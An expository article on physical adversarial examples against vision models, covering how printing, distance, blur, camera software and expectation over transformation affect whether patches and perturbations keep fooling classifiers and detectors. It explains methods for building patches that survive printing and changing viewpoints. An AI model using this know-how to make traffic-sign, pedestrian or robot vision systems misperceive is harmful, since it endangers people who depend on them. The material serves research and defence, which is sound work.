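# Why some physical adversarial examples work across viewpoints and lighting: explanations from inside vision models

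## Physical adversarial examples and the parts of a vision model

A physical adversarial example is an object, a print or a pattern of light that causes a computer vision model to err when a camera photographs it. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. They then added a printed sticker to the table, and VGG16 labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence.

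Most changes that fool a vision model are far more fragile than that sticker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first effective method against neural networks to 2013, when two groups independently computed small changes to an input that altered a model's answer. Such changes exist only in an image file, and many stop working once someone prints the picture and photographs the print. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this under mild conditions, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. Photographing the prints undid 12.5% of the coarsest changes and about 90% of some of the finest. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances. From 1.5 metres, the object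 detector YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the clean ones.

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions, and argued that a success would offer real insight into how deep networks represent patterns. Successes followed quickly, but the insight has been slower to come. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, for instance, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled "rifle" from most angles.

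### Perturbations, patches and the step through the camera

Researchers have no single agreed definition of an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and adopted the broad definition from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err. Much of the work they criticised used a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from an image the model handles correctly and may change it only slightly. The narrower definition fits physical attacks poorly, because anyone can see the toaster sticker or a handwritten label on an object, even though the label does not look odd. Here, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would not,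 and the alteration is called the perturbation.

For small changes the mathematics is short. Let $x$ be the clean image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{with no pixel value changing by more than } \epsilon.$$

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set $\epsilon$ to 16 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale for the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. An attacker with full access to the model (a white-box attack) can compute the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss, and move every pixel a little in the harmful direction. An attacker without access (a black-box attack) must query the model or work on a substitute. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong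 answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "toaster".

An adversarial patch can have any pixel values, but it can cover only a small region of the image. If $m$ is a mask with value 1 inside the region and 0 outside, $p$ is the patch, and $x$ is the original image, the altered image is $(1-m)\,x + m\,p$.

A digital attack feeds the altered file straight to the model. In a physical attack two more steps intervene, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey that shares its title with Kurakin's paper, write as

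$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c).$$

$M$ is manufacturing, such as printing, which has limited colours and resolution. $R$ is re-sampling, in which the camera turns the object back into pixels. The variable $c$ represents the conditions when the photograph is taken, which are angle, distance, light and weather. The plus sign is only approximate for a patch, because a patch hides whatever is behind it. The attacker chooses $\delta$ once, but $c$ is different in every photograph.

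Besides stickers, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists camouflage textures, which wrap around a solid object such as a car or a shirt, and optical attacks, which shine a projector or a laser at the object. *VIPA* (2026), which presents a projector attack, notes that capturing a scene with a real camera can easily erase subtle perturbations. A patch that software pastes into an image file is still a digital attack, even if its designer plans to print it later. Papers do not always make this distinction clear, which affects how far their results apply to physical attacks.

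### Transfer across conditions and transfer between models

Authors in this literature use "transferability" for two different properties, which causes confusion. A perturbation transfers across conditions when it keeps fooling the same model as the viewpoint, distance, lighting or camera changes. It transfers between models when it was made against one model and also fools another.

Kurakin and colleagues use the word "transfer" in two senses. They describe examples that transfer to "the union of the camera and Inception" (their classifier), and also examples made for one model that a second model misclassifies. Brown and colleagues test "transferability" into the physical world and, a paragraph later, "transferability" to a phone app they had not attacked. Newer work tends to separate the two. In their survey, Wang, Liu and colleagues call survival under changing conditions "robustness"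 and keep "transferability" for other models, while *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports "multi-view robustness" and "cross-model transferability" separately.

Success across models and success across viewpoints have also been measured separately. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which didn't involve a camera, a standard iterative attack on the convolutional network ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled another convolutional network, VGG-16, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) kept the model fixed and moved the camera. They optimised patches against a vision transformer, printed them, attached them to seven objects including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photos per scene. The patches succeeded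 in 62.57% of photos taken from under a metre away and within 15 degrees of head-on, but in 0.19% of those taken from the same distance at more than 45 degrees to the side.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but this success did not generalise to other systems. One likely factor was "spatial memorization", a common design in such systems that stores where signs stand. A failed attack on a whole product may therefore be weak evidence about the vision model inside it.

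The toaster photo is evidence that the patch works under changed physical conditions, not that it transfers between models. Brown and colleagues used VGG16 as one of five models while optimising the patch, so VGG16's error shows that the pattern survived printing and photographing. On the phone app, the patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. Why some perturbations survive a change of view is a question about one model under many conditions. Results on transfer between models help answer it only with an extra argument, for example that transfer and surviving a change of view both depend on features that many networks share.

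### From pixels to logits

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers, and the working part of a layer is the filter, a small block of learned weights that often covers three by three positions. The network slides the filter across the grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and usually sets negative totals to zero:

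$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{u,v,c} w_k(u,v,c)\, h(i+u,\, j+v,\, c)\Big).$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $k$ numbers the filter, $b_k$ is a learned constant, and the sum runs over the filter's positions and the input's channels. The first layer has three input channels, one for each colour. Each filter's grid of results then becomes one input channel for the next layer, and later layers may have hundreds or thousands of channels. Early filters tend to react to edges and colour contrasts. Later filters combine channels from the layer before, cover more of the image, and tend to react to textures and parts of objects.

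Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing a group of neighbouring values with their maximum or their average. ResNet-50 ends with an extreme case: it averages each of its 2,048 final channels over the entire picture, which leaves 2,048 numbers and no record of where anything was. The last layer then computes one weighted sum of these numbers per class. That score is the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

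$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

The exponential makes confidence slightly misleading. For VGG16 to assign "toaster" 99%, the toaster logit had to be at least about 4.6 higher than every other logit, including the banana's. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes a further increase of about 2.3, even though the percentage barely changes.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called an image token. Papers often call these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. The common model ViT-B/16 uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. Attention heads then move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to form a weighted mix of what those tokens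 contain. A token under a sticker can therefore affect a token in the far corner of the image in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to carry a signal that far. Other components, called MLP blocks, process each token separately.

Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite a token. They add to it, and Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the running total, known as the residual stream, as

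$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum \text{heads} + \sum \text{MLP blocks}.$$

Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can remove or swap one of them and leave the rest alone.

Many vision transformers also have a summary token, usually written CLS, that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information through attention, and the model computes the logits from its final value. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, computes its logits by comparing a summary vector for the image with a vector for each candidate text, so it has no fixed list of classes.

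### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is the number that a unit of the network outputs for a given input, such as one value in a channel or one entry in a token. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge, fur, or perhaps a printed word. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the network and $v$ is the feature's direction, with length one, the strength of the feature is the dot product $h \cdot v$. A feature does not necessarily correspond to a single unit.

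A circuit is a small set of connected components that carry out a particular computation. Żukowska and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and their additions to the residual stream as edges, and define a circuit as a subset of the edges. The circuit is faithful if the model's performance on the task stays within a small tolerance of the original when only those edges carry the relevant signal.

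Researchers use several tools to study how a vision model produces its output. A heatmap colours each region of an image by its estimated contribution to the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Activation patching, which is unrelated to adversarial patches, replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run to test whether that activation causes the output. Researchers developed much of this toolkit on language models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies such methods to vision and describes the internal workings of vision models as still understudied.

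### What a mechanistic explanation must deliver

A mechanistic explanation of a physical attack has to identify the internal features that produce the effect. This means finding which directions in which layer change when the sticker enters the frame, and whether they still change when the camera moves. Brown and colleagues suggested that classifiers learn to detect the most salient item in a picture, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. This may well be right, but they offered it as a belief, without measuring anything inside the network or identifying the features that make an item salient.

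The explanation also has to show that changing those features changes the output, because a successful attack changes many things inside a network, and many of those changes may be side effects. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) test patches against models that steer robot arms. The patches pull the model's attention away from the object named in the instruction, and in simulation they made the robot fail in 72% to 90% of episodes under the default settings. However, the paper calls the shift in attention an operational proxy and does not claim that it causes the failures. Żukowska and colleagues go further by testing an intervention. They located a circuit in CLIP that carries the attack when misleading text is added to images of objects, and suppressing the matching directions along that circuit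 worked as a defence. They do not establish the distance or angle at which the text would stop affecting the model.

Finally, the explanation has to predict the conditions under which the attack fails. Yuan and Zhang call the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds its "operational envelope". Under a metre, as above, a steep angle destroyed the attack almost completely. Between one and three metres, however, the success rate was 60.71% near head-on and 66.89% beyond 45 degrees, so oblique views do not always defeat the patch. (The figures pool seven scenes, and a different mix of objects at each angle could account for some of the reversal.) Software that warps a flat patch and pastes it into the picture predicted about 60% success in the close, steep views where the printed patch almost never worked. A claim that a particular feature explains the attack can be tested on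 real photographs. If that feature is just as strong in the photos where the attack fails, it is the wrong feature, or at best one of several that have to act together.

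## What printing, distance and the camera do to a perturbation

Ink, light, air, lens, sensor and software each change a printed pattern before it reaches a vision model. Some of these changes brighten or fade the whole pattern evenly. Others remove particular colours or fine detail, and a perturbation that depends on those colours or that detail stops working.

### The first print-and-photograph measurements

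Kurakin and colleagues measured the combined loss in 2016. They altered photographs to fool the classifier Inception v3, printed clean and altered versions on an office printer, and photographed the sheets by hand with a phone. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop each picture to its original size. Straightening removed most of the effect of viewpoint, so the experiment mainly tested ink, light, lens, sensor and file format.

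Their measure was the destruction rate. Let $C(X,y)$ equal 1 if the model gives image $X$ its correct label $y$ and 0 otherwise, let $\overline{C}$ be the reverse, and let $T$ be the transformation, here printing and photographing. Then

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv},y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv},y^k)}.$$

The ratio covers only images that the model got right when clean and wrong when altered, and it is the fraction of those that the model got right again in the photograph.

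The one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance, $X_{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X L)$. The basic iterative attack moves pixels by one brightness step at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move. A targeted version of the iterative attack pushes the image towards the class that the model rated least likely. For randomly chosen images, the destruction rates were:

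| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | One-step | Basic iterative | Iterative, least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values that a photograph disturbs. Their results on images where the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence fit this explanation. Selecting such images should have lowered the destruction rate. At the largest allowance, the one-step rate did fall, to 5.1%, but the basic iterative rate rose to 60.0%. High confidence on the digital file therefore did not reliably predict that an iterative attack would survive printing.

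These rates are rough because each comes from at most 102 images. They also don't correct for mistakes caused by the camera alone. In the images selected for the one-step attack, Inception labelled every clean file correctly but only 77% to 89% of the photographed clean prints, so some attacks that appear to survive are probably ordinary errors on poor photographs.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied single changes in software to 1,000 images to find out which part of the process destroyed the adversarial examples. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

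### Ink, surface and light

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible, and the average colourfulness fell by 46%.

Attack designers often use a non-printability score, which penalises colours that printers reproduce badly. Woo and Lee (2026) use one in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Shrestha and colleagues object that such scores usually rely on a generic list of colours rather than on the printer being used. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models, instead photographs a printed colour board and trains a small network to predict how each colour will print.

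Printing can remove much of a patch's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested patches on two object detectors. The detectors' average confidence in the target object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally and 0.90 with the same patch printed. They blame colour in part, because 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure counts any difference, however small, and 78% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest change in any one pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 brightness steps after printing, against 75 between repeat photographs. The experiment did not vary colour alone, so it cannot show how much of the lost effect was due to colour.

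Shrestha and colleagues isolated the effect of colour, although in rendered scenes. They optimised pairs of roof decals to hide vehicles from aerial cameras, varying only the available colours within each pair. One palette was evenly spaced, and the other came from measurements of a printer's output. The duller printer palette strengthened the attack on three of six segmentation models that label every pixel from a fixed list of classes. It weakened the attack on a segmentation model that takes text prompts and on two of four detectors.

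Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more patches and found no support for the obvious explanation, that a duller palette steers the optimiser towards coarse structure that survives at a distance. Colourfulness beyond the printer's level made no difference, and success rates showed no trend with the number of inks. But the choice of hues can matter a great deal, since three palettes that differed mainly in hue, with the same number of inks and similar lightness and colourfulness, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. Losing vivid colours need not weaken an attack if the optimiser works within the limit from the start.

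Changes in lighting have a simpler effect, at least on matt paper. The light leaving each point is roughly the incoming light times the fraction that the ink reflects. If pale stripes reflect 80% and dark stripes 20%, their contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.6 in both dim and bright light. Glare lowers the contrast because it adds the same amount of light to both. If the glare equals half the incoming light, the stripes reach the camera at 1.3 and 0.7 times the incoming light, and the contrast drops to 0.3. Coloured light also does damage by shifting the balance between colour channels, and shadow edges do so by adding a pattern. In the simulated scenes of Shrestha and colleagues, attack success ranged only from 10.8% to 17.4% between morning, midday and evening, though always in clear weather.

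### Distance and angle

An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ spans $fL/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, so doubling the distance halves its size in the image. Shrestha and colleagues designed a two-metre decal as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, for an altitude at which one pixel covers 5.6 cm. At that altitude the decal is about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven cells. A pixel grid cannot record a pattern that repeats at intervals shorter than two pixels (11 cm here), so finer patterns on the decal are lost even if the printer reproduces them perfectly.

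Turning a flat patch away from the camera by an angle $\theta$ shrinks its image in one direction by a factor of $\cos\theta$, to 71% of its original width at 45 degrees and 34% at 70 degrees. Fine detail disappears first in that direction, and the shapes in the pattern also change.

Over long distances the air also has an effect. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, model it as a gradual mixing with the colour of the sky $S$:

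$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $\beta$ is larger in hazy air. The difference between any two points of the pattern shrinks by $e^{-\beta d}$, so haze fades coarse and fine detail equally.

In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the printer-palette decal succeeded in 69.1% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. Tilting the view also reduced success, from 28.9% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The fall with altitude is consistent with lost detail. The fall with angle is harder to interpret because the optimiser used only near-vertical views, so the decal might have failed at large tilts even in a perfectly sharp image. In a small physical test, printed decals on model cars failed in all 21 pairs of photographs, but that result is compatible with any true success rate up to 13.3%, including the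 simulation's 12.1%.

### Blur and sampling

Lenses blur, and many cameras add a filter that blurs the image slightly on purpose. A Gaussian curve, whose width is its standard deviation $\sigma$, is a convenient approximation. Take a grating, a pattern of smooth stripes whose brightness follows $\cos(2\pi f x)$, with $f$ in cycles per pixel. Blurring replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours:

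$$\int \frac{e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\cos\big(2\pi f(x-t)\big)\,dt \;=\; e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}\cos(2\pi f x).$$

The stripes keep their position and spacing, but their contrast is multiplied by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$ pixel, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep about 98% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 73%, every 4 pixels 29%, and every 2 pixels less than 1%.

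The same numbers show that blur removes more contrast as the camera moves away. Suppose a stripe pattern repeats every 32 pixels when the camera is two metres away. At eight metres it repeats every 8 pixels, and at sixteen metres every 4. If the blur stays at one pixel, the stripes keep 98% of their contrast at two metres but only 29% at sixteen.

The sensor then averages the light over each of its square elements, which reduces the contrast of the 4-pixel stripes by another tenth and barely affects the 32-pixel ones. Sampling can also turn a fine texture into a coarse one that was never on the print. If stripes repeat every 1.25 pixels and the blur has not removed them, the sensor records stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. This effect, called moiré, also appears in photographs of finely striped shirts.

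Attack designers have often simulated distance only by shrinking the patch in software. Cheng and colleagues compared shrunken patches with photographs of printed ones and found that the two looked less alike as distance grew. They replaced the shrinking step with a simulation that applies haze, blur, sensor averaging and the camera's automatic effects in turn, with 15 adjustable values fitted to photographs of prints.

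### Noise, camera software and compression

Sensor noise can hide a faint pattern without removing it. Random errors partly cancel when averaged over a large area. If they are independent, averaging 100 pixels cuts the typical error to a tenth. A weak tint spread over a wide region can therefore stand out from noise that would hide an equally weak change to a single pixel.

The camera's software next fills in missing colours (most sensor elements record only red, green or blue), reduces noise and adjusts tone. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scenes with six cameras. Detection of people without patches stayed fairly stable across the cameras, but AdvPatch, a much-copied 2019 patch for hiding people from detectors, succeeded in 35% of the 20 Canon photographs and none of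 the 20 iPhone photographs.

In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, AdvPatch's success rate rose under all four simulated settings for in-camera processing, from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. A patch of random noise also did better, so part of the rise probably comes from the processing making images harder for the detector in general. These results do not support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that in-camera processing inherently weakens attacks.

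The last step is compression. JPEG splits the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of cosine waves. It usually rounds off the finest waves most heavily, so fine detail loses the most, as it does with blur.

### Does low frequency make an attack strong?

Blur, distance and compression all preserve coarse (low-frequency) patterns better than fine ones. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022), for instance, makes a patch depend more on its low frequencies so that it loses less of its effectiveness when it appears small.

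It is tempting to go further and say that low frequency is what makes a perturbation strong. Splitting the pattern into waves, as JPEG does, shows why this does not follow. For a small perturbation, the change in a logit $z$ is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_k G_k\,H_k\,\delta_k .$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the amount of wave $k$ in the pattern, $H_k$ is the fraction that reaches the model, and $G_k$ is the model's sensitivity to that wave in that image. The blur calculation gives $H_k$, which is larger for coarse waves, but it gives no information about $G_k$.

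Some experiments on digital images suggest that models are sensitive to coarse changes. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added random noise to images and found that coarse noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than unrestricted noise of equal size. They also tested an attack that had full access to the model but could change only the coarsest 1/64 of the waves that make up an image. It still succeeded every time, but the mean squared change to the image had to be about 2.5 times as large as without this limit.

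Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran a more direct test, also without a camera. They restricted an attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using the same number of frequencies each time, and compared these versions with an unrestricted attack. The low-frequency version always beat the other restricted versions. It clearly beat the unrestricted attack only against defended models, most of which combined adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) with a step that cleaned up the image first. Against ordinary models, it did worse than the unrestricted attack when the attacker had full access to the model, and no better when a perturbation made on one model was tried on another.

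The two papers are compatible. Most of the size of random noise is in waves that have little effect, so confining the noise to a useful range helps. An attack that follows the gradient can already find useful waves at any frequency, so restricting it only removes some of them. For an ordinary model, then, $G_k$ is substantial for fine waves too. Sharma and colleagues argue that the defences had reduced the models' vulnerability mainly at higher frequencies and left them vulnerable at low ones.

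When Sharma and colleagues put clean-up steps, including denoising, smoothing and random resizing, in front of an adversarially trained model, the advantage of low-frequency perturbations grew. These steps resemble parts of the imaging chain, so the result may also apply to cameras. It is what we would expect if coarse perturbations work well physically because more of the perturbation survives imaging, not because what survives has a stronger effect on the model.

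### Patches built from flat regions of colour

If coarse structure survives printing, distance and the camera better than fine detail, a designer can build it into the patch. A common method is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so encourages smooth colour gradients. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) add a stronger constraint by building patches from superpixels, small irregular regions of a single colour. Blur softens the border of a superpixel but leaves most of its interior unchanged if the superpixel is wider than the blur.

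At each step of the optimisation, an algorithm called SLIC groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, and gives every pixel the average colour $\hat{C}$ of its group. The optimiser must then work out how a change to one original pixel $C_j$ would affect the grouped patch. Treating the groups as momentarily fixed, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}_i}{\partial C_j} = \begin{cases} 1/|S| & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same group } S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

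Each pixel receives the average gradient of its group, so an improvement that depends on a single pixel mostly cancels out. New groups form at every step, so their borders can move as the patch develops.

Bagley and colleagues optimised their patches against the person detector YOLOv2. They tested the patches digitally and measured the detector's average precision, which falls as it misses more people and was set at 100 for images without a patch. Average precision was 92.2 with random noise, 25.0 with AdvPatch, and 22.2 and 16.3 with two superpixel patches. Grouping the pixels only after optimisation gave 30.6, so the benefit came from grouping them during optimisation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels were too coarse to be effective.

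The physical measurements used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, with the patch on a digital screen in front of them. The camera stood two to nine metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. The superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than AdvPatch in most positions, although the results varied erratically with distance. Using a screen allowed patches to be swapped without moving anything, but it also meant that the measurements included no loss from ink or paper.

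Tests with real people were less encouraging. Bagley and colleagues compared one superpixel patch with AdvPatch as people moved and turned. They didn't compute a success rate, but both patches failed in most of the positions shown. Transfer between models was weaker still. In digital tests, the superpixel patches affected every other detector tested, though often only modestly. Bagley and colleagues describe the results of the physical transfer tests as not good enough to report. A coarser pattern seems to have helped against the model it was made for, under controlled conditions, but to have done little for transfer between models.

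### When the pattern survives but its effect does not

A perturbation must survive printing and photography to work as a physical attack, but surviving them is not sufficient. A coarse checkerboard would survive better than almost any adversarial patch, yet there is no reason to expect it to make a classifier output "toaster". In the formula above, a large $H_k$ does not help where $G_k$ is small or has the wrong sign.

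Cheng and colleagues found that their patches needed different coarse patterns at short and long range, so improving the attack at one distance harmed it at the other. A coarse pattern that works at four metres may still be plainly visible at 40 but no longer have the right effect, because it covers far fewer pixels and the network processes it at a different scale. To fix this, they reserved the coarse structure for long range and used fine texture for short range, where the camera can still record it.

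The best placement for a patch can also change between digital and printed tests. Woo and Lee found that strips laid around a car suppressed an aerial detector best in digital tests, but a sheet on the roof worked better when the patches were printed. They attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible, which would mean the strips did worse because the camera didn't reliably capture their pattern. A change in the model's response to the strips could produce the same reversal, and success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

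When a printed adversarial example fails to fool a model, comparing the photograph with the original design can help explain why. A researcher can straighten the photo, as Kurakin and colleagues did, and measure how much of the pattern remains at each level of detail. If most of it is missing, the print or the camera probably caused the failure. If the pattern is largely intact and the model still answers correctly, the explanation has to be in how the network responds to it.

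## How optimising over many conditions selects a perturbation

An attacker cannot control the angle or lighting in which a camera will see a sticker, but can simulate many angles and lighting conditions while designing it. Athalye and colleagues made this a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT), and used it to make the turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle". EOT selects a perturbation for its average effect over randomly sampled viewing conditions, and patch designers now use it routinely.

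### The objective, term by term

Call the original texture $x$, the altered texture $x'$ and the class the attacker wants $y^*$. Athalye and colleagues look for the $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big].$$

The attacker chooses $T$, a distribution of viewing conditions, and $t$ is one condition drawn from it. For a 3D object, $t(x')$ is a picture of the object with the altered texture, in one random pose and light. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such draws.

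The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target class. Because of the logarithm, raising this probability from 90% to 99% in some pose adds only 0.1 to the objective, whereas raising it from 1% to 10% adds 2.3. The optimiser therefore gains most by improving the attack in the poses where it does worst.

The second term penalises visible change. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between a stronger attack and a subtler texture. The distance is measured between the two textures as the camera would see them, so a change to the turtle's belly counts only in poses that show the belly.

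Because it is impossible to average over every possible pose, the method draws a batch of conditions at each step. It renders a picture for each, computes how each texture pixel affects the objective, and moves the texture slightly in the direction that helps on average. Rendering is simple enough to allow this because, for a fixed pose, every pixel in the picture is a weighted mix of texture pixels plus a background. The picture can be written as $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the texture and $M$ and $b$ depend on the pose. Athalye and colleagues used 40 poses per step for their 3D objects and, to save time, reused up to 32 of them from the previous step. New poses matter because a texture optimised on the same 40 views throughout could work from those views and fail between them.

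### What averaging selects in a linear model

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows what the averaging does. Suppose the target's score is a weighted sum of pixels, $w\cdot x$, and condition $t$ turns a texture $x$ into the picture $A_t x + b_t$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the texture then raises the score by $w\cdot(A_t\delta)$, which equals $(A_t^{\top}w)\cdot\delta$. The average gain is

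$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[(A_t^{\top}w)\cdot\delta\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[A_t]^{\top}w\big)\cdot\delta=\bar g\cdot\delta .$$

Each $A_t^{\top}w$ is the pattern that would work best on the object in condition $t$, and $\bar g$ is the average of those patterns. If $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$, the best choice points along $\bar g$ and gains $\epsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert$ on average. Components that help in one condition and hurt equally in another cancel in the average, leaving only those that help consistently.

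Suppose, for example, that the picture may shift sideways by 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels, with equal probability, and $w$ contains a grating that repeats every 4 pixels. The four shifted copies of the grating add up to zero, so a perturbation made of these stripes raises the score at one shift and lowers it by the same amount two pixels further on. A grating that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 65% of its strength in the average, one that repeats every 16 keeps 91%, and one that repeats every 32 keeps 98%. Blur also favours coarse stripes, but by erasing the fine ones from the picture. With shifts, the fine stripes appear at full contrast in every picture, but their effects on the score cancel in the average.

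Unlike movement, a change in brightness cannot reverse the effect of $\delta$ in a linear model. It only scales the effect in proportion. Doubling the light, for example, doubles the effect. The perturbation that optimisation selects therefore depends mostly on movement.

Yuan and Zhang found something similar in a real network. They optimised patches with different parts of EOT and tested them in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Patches made without EOT almost never worked outside the view they were designed for. Patches made with only geometric changes did about as well as those made with full EOT when the viewing angle changed, but full EOT worked over a wider range of distances. Patches made with only blur, noise and compression, or only camera downscaling, had almost no effect in most views. The test varied viewpoint and distance but not lighting, so it favoured geometric changes to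 some extent.

### Why a network can keep what a linear model loses

A linear model applies the same weights to every picture, but in a network, different filters respond to different pictures because a rectifier sets negative totals to zero. This is enough for the fine grating to keep its effect when it shifts. For example, four filters can be tuned to the 4-pixel grating, each offset from the last by one pixel. Wherever the stripes land, one filter matches them fully, two give zero, and one gives a negative total that the rectifier removes. The sum of the four outputs is therefore the same at every shift, whereas without the rectifier the outputs would cancel.

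A published method depends on ignoring this difference. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted perturbations that would transfer between models, and worked only with digital images. They averaged the loss over copies of an image shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction. To avoid computing hundreds of gradients, they computed one, at the unshifted image, and smoothed it:

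$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,S_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J(x)\big)\;=\;W * \nabla J(x).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $S_{-i,-j}$ shifts a gradient back into place, $w_{ij}$ is the weight given to each shift, and $W*$ means blurring with those weights. This is the linear result with the gradient in place of $w$.

The shortcut relies on the gradient barely changing when the image shifts. Dong and colleagues justify this by saying that convolutional networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted images. But if a network's loss were identical at every shift, its gradient would shift with the image, so shifting the gradients back and averaging them would return the original gradient without smoothing. In the four-filter example, the shortcut deletes the fine grating that true averaging keeps.

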